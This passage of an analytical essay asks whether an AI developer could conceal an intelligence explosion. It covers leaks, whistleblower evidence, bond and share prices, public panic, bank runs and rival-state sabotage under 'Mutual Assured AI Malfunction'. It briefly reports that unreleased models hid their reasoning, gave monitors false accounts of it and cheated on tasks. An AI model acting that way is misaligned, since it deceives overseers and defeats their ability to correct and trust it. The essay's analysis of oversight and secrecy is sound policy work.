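Some critics reply that a company needs customers for their data as well as their money. If training depended on millions of people using the newest model, the company would have to release it. Anthropic's use of Model 2 to generate data suggests that internal work can supply at least some of the training data. AI research also involves many coding tasks that a computer can grade without customers. Data about what ordinary users want would be harder to replace, but a company could collect much of it from its weaker public model.

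The author expects builders to finish most of the data centres before an explosion begins, and satellite images don't show which models the chips are running. Somebody might still calculate that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but the author thinks this would be very hard, especially if the company served small, efficient models to the public and kept most of its chips for research.

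### Whether outsiders would notice a jump

The most persistent critic in the comments doubted that a company would have much to hide. This commenter expected AI to improve steadily, with several companies staying close to one another and cheap models doing much of what the best ones could. If so, rivals would soon release something similar to whatever the leader was hiding. The commenter added that if only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, foreign governments would know which companies to watch.

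The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If a company's internal pace quadruples and its release schedule stays the same, each new model will improve on the last by four times as much as before. Customers would notice, so a company that wanted to keep a takeoff secret would have to hold its models back or release weaker versions.

The company would then need an excuse for not releasing its new model. The author suggests it could say that the model cheats too much on its tasks to be safe. This excuse was hypothetical in 2025, but by late 2026 companies had real trouble making their best models safe, so an outsider could no longer infer much from the excuse alone. Someone would have to examine the model to tell whether the delay was honest.

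Competition is probably the better objection. It limits how long one company's secret stays valuable, but it doesn't prevent the company from keeping that secret through the early stage. A six-month lead is short by ordinary commercial standards, but a company could make a great deal of progress in that time during a takeoff.

### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them didn't know what they were making. The project began in 1942, and the public learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Harry Truman, who gave final approval for the bomb's use, had heard little about it as vice-president and received a full briefing only after he became president.

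The project failed to keep its secret from the Soviet Union, then an ally. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave the Soviets information about the design of the plutonium bomb. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on the American one.

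Compared with the Manhattan Project, a company today might need to keep its secret for months instead of years, and it could employ far fewer people. But it couldn't censor newspapers or open its employees' mail, and its staff wouldn't be working in wartime. A smaller staff would help less against spies than against leaks to the press. Fuchs was one of a small group who understood the whole design, and the Soviet Union needed only a few people like him. Foreign spies today might not need anyone inside the company, because they could copy files over a network.

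Foreign spies could discover a secret AI project years before the public learns of it, as happened with the Manhattan Project. Supporters of openness sometimes argue that a government would therefore gain little by demanding secrecy, since foreign intelligence services would find out anyway. But discovery by spies wouldn't produce any public debate, and it might start a race that few people on either side knew about.

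Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, detected the American and British atomic bomb effort without any secret documents. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. While serving in the air force in early 1942, Flyorov searched scientific journals in a library for responses to the discovery and found none. The leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. His letter was not the first warning, because Soviet spies had already sent reports from Britain.

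Outsiders can learn from a company's silence only when it is new. AI companies already publish little about how they train their best models, so an outsider can infer almost nothing from the lack of a paper on training methods. An outsider would learn more if Anthropic stopped publishing its R&D Automation Index, or if a well-known group of researchers suddenly stopped publishing. Suppose a company would stop publishing such an index with 80% probability if a takeoff had begun and 20% otherwise. An outsider who had put the chance of a takeoff at 5% should then raise it to about 17%. That would justify asking questions, but the company might also have stopped because the index was expensive to produce or embarrassing.

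### More than two dozen sources

Employees can reveal a lot about a company's secret models without publishing a document. In November 2026, Axios reported that the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources also said that some models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it, and that some employees wanted to keep future models internal while others wanted to stop training new ones.

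The companies did not deny the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

So many sources make it unlikely that one resentful or excitable employee invented the story. Their number also suggests that a company of the present size would struggle to keep a takeoff secret, although some of the sources may have worked elsewhere. But Mills had no dated measurements of how fast the models were improving or how much of the research the models did. Her sources said the models were advancing rapidly in fields including AI research. That is consistent with a takeoff, but also with people having built a few very good models in the usual way.

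Outsiders could do less with the story because its sources were anonymous. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. A congressional committee would need to know who an employee was to question them under oath and ask for records.

Mills' report describes a proposal that companies keep their most advanced models to themselves and let outsiders use them only through products for science, business and other fields. This closely resembles the financing plan in the 2025 post. Its supporters propose it for safety, not to hide a takeoff, but it would similarly limit what outsiders could learn. They could see what a product did but couldn't test the model behind it.

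### What would make a whistleblower credible

A 2025 post describes a hypothetical case in which a researcher announces online that the intelligence explosion has started. The post suggests that readers would probably ignore the announcement because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI, though they might take a report of actual harm more seriously.

Companies' own warnings raise the same suspicion. After news of Claude Mythos leaked in the spring of 2026, a writer at Gizmodo wondered whether Anthropic had staged the leak as an advertisement, but became more inclined to think it was an accident after the company also leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A commenter on the 2025 post suggested that a company could spread fake leaks so that people would ignore a later, real one. There is no evidence that any company has done this.

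Other commenters thought a whistleblower would need proof that outsiders could examine, such as the results of an AI system's research, logs of it working alone, or a large amount of internal correspondence. The author then became somewhat more optimistic and advised potential whistleblowers to decide in advance what they would need to see and whom they would contact. Their suggestions differ in how well they could establish a takeoff:

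| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named employee's statement | That someone with access is alarmed | Outsiders can't check the claim itself |
| Research results from an AI system | What the system can do | They don't show how fast progress is |
| Logs of AI systems doing research | How much of the work AI did | The whistleblower may have chosen unusual examples |
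| Internal messages and papers in bulk | What managers believed, and when | They may expose trade secrets or dangerous methods |
| Dated test results for several models | Whether the pace is rising | Few employees have them all |

Logs and messages are now easy to forge, so outsiders would want several people to confirm that they were real, or an evaluator such as METR to compare them with the originals. Evidence from the last two rows together would come closest to proof, because it would show both how fast progress was and what the company itself thought was causing it.

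Employees who give their names are more believable than anonymous ones because they risk more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes several insiders who openly warned the public in September, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced he was leaving Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps what is at stake. Such statements show sincere concern, but outsiders can't use them to measure a takeoff.

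The law protects some whistleblowers, mostly those who go to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. Developers can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The act covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but not reports to a newspaper. California's older whistleblower law covers other employees too, if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

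When Anthropic listed its shares, its staff also gained protection under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect those who go public about an imminent danger.

A company that speeds up its own research usually breaks no law, so an engineer who saw the pace triple might have no violation to report and might struggle to show a specific danger. The engineer's best evidence would also be mostly trade secrets. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Someone with good evidence of a legal takeoff would therefore take a considerable risk by revealing it, especially to the press.

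### Whether prices could give a takeoff away

Financial markets offer another way to learn something that nobody has announced, since people who suspect a takeoff can try to profit from it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that the clearest sign would be high real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, and developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. Either way, fewer people want to lend, and borrowers have to offer a higher rate. A standard equation expresses this:

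r = ρ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth rate, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, including for their chance of dying. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year lifts the real rate from 3% to 31%. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were pricing in little chance of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or else were badly wrong.

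The rise to 31% assumes that investors are certain of 30% growth. If they instead see a 10% chance of 30% growth throughout the next ten years and a 90% chance of the usual 2%, the ten-year real rate rises only from about 3% to about 4%, with the same values of σ and ρ. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade has nearly the same effect, because in both cases there is a 10% chance that a bond will be worth little or nothing to its owner.

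A change of one percentage point can easily have other causes. Estimates of the American natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail after temporary disturbances passed, have risen by about that much since 2020, and some economists credit AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested this in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* by adding up the changes in the three days around each major model release. Each of their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across those windows. AI news therefore seems to have lowered the rate slightly instead of raising it.

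*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around the dates of 30 model releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields rose around a typical release of a model that anyone can download. When releases of downloadable and closed models were counted together, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

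The theory may also be wrong about which way interest rates would move. Caleb Maresca, an economist whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This could happen if AI enriches people who own risky assets, while everyone else expects to have less and buys safe bonds. Chow and colleagues had anticipated an objection about inequality and replied that prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy, who would want to save less if they expected to become even richer. Until economists settle which effect is larger, an outsider who sees yields move can't be sure whether investors have become more or less convinced of a takeoff.

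Share prices are no easier to interpret. A takeoff might bring a company enormous profits, but it might also bring disaster, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of any future profit.

A more basic problem for all these methods is that investors can't respond to a takeoff they don't suspect. The studies of bond yields measure reactions to public model releases. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields began to move before the releases, and they point out that some outside experts had early access to the models. Information may have reached traders through those experts, though public rumours about a coming release could have had the same effect.

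Employees who knew of a takeoff could trade on it illegally. A few people's trades would barely move the market for government bonds, but they would be easier to spot in the shares or options of the company or a supplier. A securities regulator investigating insider trading could then ask brokers which customers had placed the orders. It might learn of the takeoff that way, while the public saw only an unexplained change in price.

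## How the public, markets and rival states might react

Traders can't react to a takeoff they don't suspect, and nor can anyone else. If a leak or an announcement made people suspect one, their reactions could do harm of their own. Social disruption is a change in behaviour large enough to stop markets, public services or relations between states from working as usual. News of a takeoff could cause it in at least six ways:

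| Form | How it works | What people would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | Frightened people flee or save themselves without regard for others | The danger is immediate, and the chance to escape is closing |
| Run on a bank or an asset | People withdraw or sell early because latecomers may get less | Many others are about to do the same |
| Fear for jobs | Households save instead of spending, and businesses lose sales | AI will soon do their own work |
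| Political backlash | Voters and legislators demand limits on AI | The danger is real, and a law could reduce it |
| Violence | A few people attack staff or buildings | Lawful methods have failed, and an attack would work |
| Pre-emptive action by a state | A rival government sabotages the project | The project threatens its survival, and waiting would be too late |

All six depend on belief, so a convincing false alarm could cause any of them.

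### Would people panic?

Sociologists who study disasters have looked for panic for decades and seldom found it, though officials often assume that frightening news makes people lose control. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, concluded that panic is rare, usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes a later letter in which Quarantelli told a colleague that nearly 700 field studies had produced only "a very few marginal instances" of it.

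Two radio broadcasts are the closest parallels to news of a takeoff, because both described a danger that listeners couldn't see. In 1938 an American programme presented a Martian invasion as news. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience believed the story at all and that the tales of people fleeing came from newspapers, although a well-known study treated the result as mass panic. Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear accident. Within an hour, other media were describing widespread panic, but a careful survey found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the report, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

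People in real danger also behave better than they do in films. When fire killed 165 people at a Kentucky nightclub in 1977, most customers lined up at the exits. Clarke argues that more would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* says that people usually panic only when they expect to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing fast, fleeing seems the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Few of these conditions would hold after news of a takeoff. There would be no exit to rush towards, and people who see no escape, such as miners trapped behind a rockfall, tend not to panic.

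Unlike a takeoff, the disasters in these studies, such as fires and earthquakes, happen in one place, where people can see who needs help. Clarke explains people's good behaviour in disasters by the everyday rule of helping whoever is nearby. In a takeoff, someone might decide alone, on a phone, whether to move their savings. Clarke's rule would do little to restrain them, because they would never meet the person who lost money as a result. Quarantelli leaves financial panics to economists, so his evidence is of little use for judging whether a takeoff could cause a bank run.

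Elites may be a bigger worry than the public. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) draws on the 2001 American anthrax attacks to argue that elites can fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. Elites have long feared panic. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the power company hid the seriousness of the situation even from government officials, to "ease the level of panic and concern". A note added later to *Fear of Fear* (2003) says that officials and experts who knew the 2004 Asian tsunami might be coming decided against a warning for the same reason.

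Panic among leaders would be less common than fear among the public, but it could do more damage than public reactions such as hoarding food, because a frightened minister can close the banks or order an attack on a data centre.

### How a sound bank can fail

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that a bank with good investments can collapse simply because its customers expect it to.

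Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank invests the $10,000. It can sell the investments today for what it paid, or hold them for a year and receive 50% more. It promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait. In an ordinary year, 20 people need their money early. The bank pays them $2,200, the other $7,800 grows to $11,700, and the 80 people who waited get about $146 each.

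Now suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can pay $110 to the first 90 people and $100 to the next person, but the last nine get nothing, so it makes sense to withdraw even for people who don't need the money. Once withdrawals reach 73, anyone who waits will get less than the $110 they could have had by withdrawing.

A bank's investments can be equally good whether or not there is a run, and only the customers' expectations of one another differ. News of a takeoff could therefore start a run even if it had nothing to do with the bank, if enough people thought others would react to it. A rumour that a secret model could break into bank accounts would be especially dangerous, and many people would find it believable. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The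 Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run on a bank, because customers get their money back even if they are last in the queue. The United States guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Businesses often hold much more than that, and they can move it quickly. Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the limit, and in March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

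Fear of a bank run can also prove groundless. Before 2000, many people expected a date fault to disable computers. Clarke recalls that Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, worried that customers would rush to withdraw their cash, but no run followed.

Share prices can fall sharply without a run of this kind, because shareholders who sell first have no claim to a fixed sum and must accept what buyers will pay. However, investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell as prices fall, which pushes prices down further. Lenders who finance data centres with short-term loans are more like bank customers, since each may refuse to renew a loan if they expect the others to refuse.

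### Fear for jobs, and violence by a few

A takeoff could disrupt the economy before it replaces many workers. People who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save, and when many people save at once, shops and manufacturers sell less. Household spending makes up about two-thirds of the American economy, so a 3% cut would reduce total demand by about 2%, enough for a mild recession. Chow and colleagues describe an opposite effect, in which people who expect to become much richer save less. Which effect is stronger depends on whether people expect to share in the new wealth.

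Fear about jobs is already common and hasn't had this result. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people permanently out of work. But a household would probably start saving only when its own income seemed at risk, not because it worried about other people's jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that more workers expected AI to make their work easier than harder, although they also tended to expect fewer jobs.

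Unlike the other public reactions, violence needs only a few people. In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans, or nearly 90 million adults, saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. If one in a million of them decided to attack a laboratory or a member of its staff, there would be about 90 attackers, too few for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. The attackers would have to believe both that the danger was close and that hurting someone would reduce it. The second belief is hard to defend when several companies are doing similar work and each can keep copies of its models in many places.

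### When a rival state might attack

The most dangerous reaction could come from another government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

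Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that discovers its rival is close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and become strong enough to dictate terms. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so it has a reason to disable the project before it is finished. A government that understands this will expect to lose its investment and will hold back. They think this situation already exists, because AI projects are much easier to damage than to defend.

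The paper sets out an escalation ladder, from mild measures to severe ones:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and break into staff devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal a model or spoil its training.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the same targets physically.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

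The whole escalation ladder depends on detection. A state has to learn of a rival's project in time and tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work. The rival also has to know that the state can do this, or the threat won't deter it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Their confidence in satellites is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's map, which covers only about 27% of the world's AI computing power after a long search by specialists. Even a complete map wouldn't reveal a takeoff that came from better software. The claim about spying is more reasonable. Anthropic polled its staff on Slack about how much faster AI made them, so a spy with access to those messages could have seen the answers months before METR reported them.

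Because a delay of weeks could cost it years' worth of progress during a takeoff, a state might not wait for proof. Let *p* be the chance it gives to a takeoff, *L* the loss it expects if it does nothing, *e* the chance that an attack would prevent that loss, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack then looks worthwhile when

p × e × L > C

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *e* is 0.5. The state would attack once *p* passed 20%, even though it still thought a takeoff unlikely. If its leaders thought national survival was at stake and put *L* at 1,000, they would attack at 2%. The numbers are invented, but they show why, between states, fear of a takeoff could be nearly as dangerous as a real one. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying, so that governments need not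 act on rumours. They also want data centres far from cities, to protect civilians if an attack comes.

One objection to MAIM is that nobody has defined what would justify an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a company that doubles its pace of research may be at the start of a takeoff or may just have better tools. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it justified an attack, and neither would know the other's threshold.

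Sabotage may also achieve too little. An attack on a building doesn't destroy ideas, and a company can keep copies of its code and models elsewhere. The attacker might gain a few months and then have to attack again. Physical destruction would work better against a project that needed one huge site than against a software-driven intelligence explosion, which could continue on whatever chips survived.

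Hendrycks and colleagues point out that saboteurs have cover because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong with the software. But secret sabotage doesn't deter a victim who never learns of it. A developer whose training run failed by accident might also blame a rival and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Finally, governments often decide that an attack is too risky. The paper mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a state has milder options against an AI project than bombing it, and they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. Both cases suggest that a government afraid of a rival's takeoff would begin with spying and hacking, and that open attack is much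 less certain than the theory requires.

### What happened to share prices

On 27 January 2025, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by about 17%, cutting its value by nearly $600 billion, the most any company had ever lost in a day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones and seemed to have been cheap to build, and investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

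It is fairly clear that DeepSeek caused the fall in share prices, because the losses were concentrated in companies that sell chips, power and equipment for AI. The timing is harder to explain, because DeepSeek had published the model a week earlier and its claims about low costs were a month old. Over the weekend before the fall, however, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Investors seem to have reacted once the news was widely discussed. The next day, Nvidia's shares rose by about half the percentage they had lost.

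Investors treated cheaper training as bad news for the main supplier of AI hardware, even though it is the kind of software progress that could drive an intelligence explosion. An outsider who expected a takeoff to raise every AI share price would have misread the fall.

A larger, market-wide fall came on 5 November 2026, the day METR reported that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 5.5%, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/5/2026* (2026). The S&P 500 had not had a worse day since April 2025.

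Reports from that day give a different cause for the fall in stocks. Associated Press describes rising worries about moratoriums on data centres after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) gives the same explanation. *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds doubts about the high valuations of AI companies and says that market coverage hadn't established the election as the only cause.

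The election doesn't fully explain the fall, since shares had risen strongly the day before, when investors already knew much of the result. METR's report could have added to the fall by making strict regulation seem more likely, or reduced it by suggesting that Anthropic would soon have better products to sell. One day's closing prices can't separate these effects. Minute-by-minute prices would help, because selling that began before METR published its report couldn't have been a response to it.

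By 11 November the S&P 500 had recovered about four-fifths of its fall, based on figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/11/2026* (2026). Good results from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, helped the recovery. The index had set a record in October, even after the attack on Hugging Face and insiders' September warnings that AI might kill everyone.

### What the public and politicians did

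Polls taken after the summer incidents found that the public was worried about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about 80% said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

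Most of this concern predates the incidents. In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of American voters already wanted to slow AI down. The wording differed too much to compare that figure with the 55% from 2026.

Polls that repeat a question give better evidence of change. The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August one was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points, so the rise may not be real. All these polls came before METR's November report, so they can't show how the public reacted to it.

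Politicians reacted more visibly. After insiders at Anthropic warned in early September that AI could end humanity, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm on Capitol Hill within days. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 23 and 24 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The House version would halt work on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was ready to oversee them (The Standard, 2026, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison.

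The news plausibly prompted some of this burst of activity, because the bills and hearings followed closely and some witnesses referred to the incidents directly. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a subcommittee that automated AI research could produce swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. But neither ban had left committee when The Standard reported on them in November. Sanders was still calling AI an emergency in December, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*.

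Voters had a more immediate effect, though on a different question. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections and reports that about 33 restrictive ones passed. People voted for them mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. METR's report came out two days after the vote, so it could not have influenced the result.

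These votes show that a backlash can hit AI companies even if nobody believes in a takeoff. They would also make it harder to measure the public's reaction to one. If a town rejected a data centre the week after an alarming leak, it would be hard to tell whether residents were reacting to the leak or objecting to the noise.

### When people don't believe the warning

A true warning might produce no reaction. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) argued that AI was advancing quickly in ways most people couldn't see. ChatGPT already answered ordinary users' everyday questions well enough, while the largest gains came in coding agents that few journalists or politicians had used. People who can't see the progress have little reason to prepare for it. Some leaders also reject the warnings. President Trump has called them a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH.

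Repeated false alarms could make the public more sceptical of later warnings. Suppose a group that issues warnings is either careful, in which case 80% of its warnings are true, or careless, in which case 10% are, and the public thinks both equally likely. People should then give its first warning a 45% chance of being true. After one false alarm, they should give the next warning about a 23% chance, and after two, about 13%. A careful group whose first few warnings happened to be false could therefore lose most of its audience.

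Evidence from tornado warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places with a higher share of false alarms. A decade later, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether its residents took shelter. Tornado warnings are also easier to check than AI warnings, because everyone knows within an hour whether the tornado came.

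People may wrongly conclude that an AI warning was false. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, so even if he were right, the first year would very likely pass without catastrophe, and many people would conclude that he had been wrong. A warning that AI research had sped up by a stated amount would be easier to check, so it would do less damage to an honest source's reputation.

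Some people may ignore a warning while others overreact to it. In September 2026, 69% of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, yet share prices reached a record the next month. The warnings worried the public and Congress, but investors apparently expected little to come of them.

### A fictional leak

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how several of these reactions might combine. It is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but it is detailed enough to test the reasoning. In the story, by September 2027 a company called OpenBrain has an internal model that speeds up its research about fiftyfold. In October, somebody leaks the *New York Times* a memo showing that humans can't reliably control the model.

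In the story, the public is furious and Congress issues subpoenas. A fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments are angry to learn that they have seen only outdated models, and several countries demand a pause. The White House puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. The committee must then choose between slowing down and racing on, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

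AI 2027 describes a political backlash but no mass panic, which agrees with the disaster research. In the scenario, the public learns about the new model through a leak about a month after the company finishes it. At fifty times the normal pace, that month contains about four years of progress. China knows much more than the public by then because it stole an earlier model in February.

The weakest part of the story may be how readily everyone believes the memo. Mills' report of November 2026 had similar content and more than two dozen sources. It led to calls for the employees to speak publicly, but no official took a seat at either company. But OpenBrain's critics have an internal document, which is easier to check than anonymous statements. The public in the story has also had months to get used to AI that can do most office work.

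Suppose a memo showed the same fiftyfold speed-up but also gave strong evidence that the model was safe and obedient. American voters would have less to fear, and Congress would have less to investigate. But by the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, an obedient superintelligence in a rival's hands threatens the survival of China's leaders, so the memo would alarm them more and could make an attack more likely.

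## Why a developer would announce or conceal a takeoff

A developer would have good reason to keep quiet about a takeoff if it expected an angry Congress, a falling share price or an attack by a rival state. It would also have reasons to announce one, because investors, customers and recruits like companies that are ahead. It could also reveal some facts and hide others, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos but said the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous to release. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, only about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access.

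Each motive for speaking or staying silent concerns particular facts and a particular audience:

| Motive | Favours | Facts concerned | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lead | Secrecy | Methods, the model itself | Rivals |
| Preventing theft | Secrecy | Methods, the model, how the company guards it | Foreign states, criminals |
| Avoiding intervention or nationalisation | Secrecy | Pace and capability | The developer's own government |
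| Not spurring rivals | Secrecy | Pace and capability | Rivals, foreign states |
| Avoiding panic | Secrecy | Pace, capability and danger | The public |
| Raising capital | Disclosure | Capability, expected profits | Investors |
| Winning customers | Disclosure | Capability | Customers |
| Recruiting | Disclosure | Research results | Researchers |
| Earning trust | Disclosure | Pace, failures, safety measures | The public, governments |
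| Getting outside help with safety | Disclosure | The model and its failures | Independent researchers |
| Slowing down together | Disclosure | Pace, with proof | Rivals, governments |

Many of these motives are compatible. A company can protect its lead by hiding its methods and still attract investors by showing results. Deciding whether to disclose its rate of progress is harder. A company that wants its rivals to slow down with it has to show how fast it is moving, but the same figures could lead regulators to intervene or rivals to speed up.

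### What AI researchers expect companies to do

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. By a looser count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

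Participants who expected secrecy most often cited competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. A company that sells an AI that can do research also sells it to its competitors. Scarce computing power came up in ten interviews. One participant thought $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be a poor use of it. Security came up in six interviews, including the risk that a rival would train a cheaper model on the released model's answers.

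Interviewees also gave reasons why a company might not keep such a model to itself. Ten interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment. A startup founder said the companies had to raise another $20 billion every year and could do so only by showing growth. Seven interviews mentioned government intervention, and one researcher expected that if a company tried to keep the model to itself, "the FBI would raid them". Six mentioned company culture, four mentioned the value of selling to experts in other fields, and three mentioned the difficulty of keeping secrets.

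These counts show which arguments researchers find natural, but they are weak evidence of what companies will do. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited declined, and the sample was not random. The researchers used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. They conducted the interviews before the incidents of 2026 and Anthropic's share listing. "Internal" usually meant withheld from the public but not necessarily from the government, so participants who expected a company to keep its model internal could still have expected it to tell officials.

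### Why release could cost more and earn less

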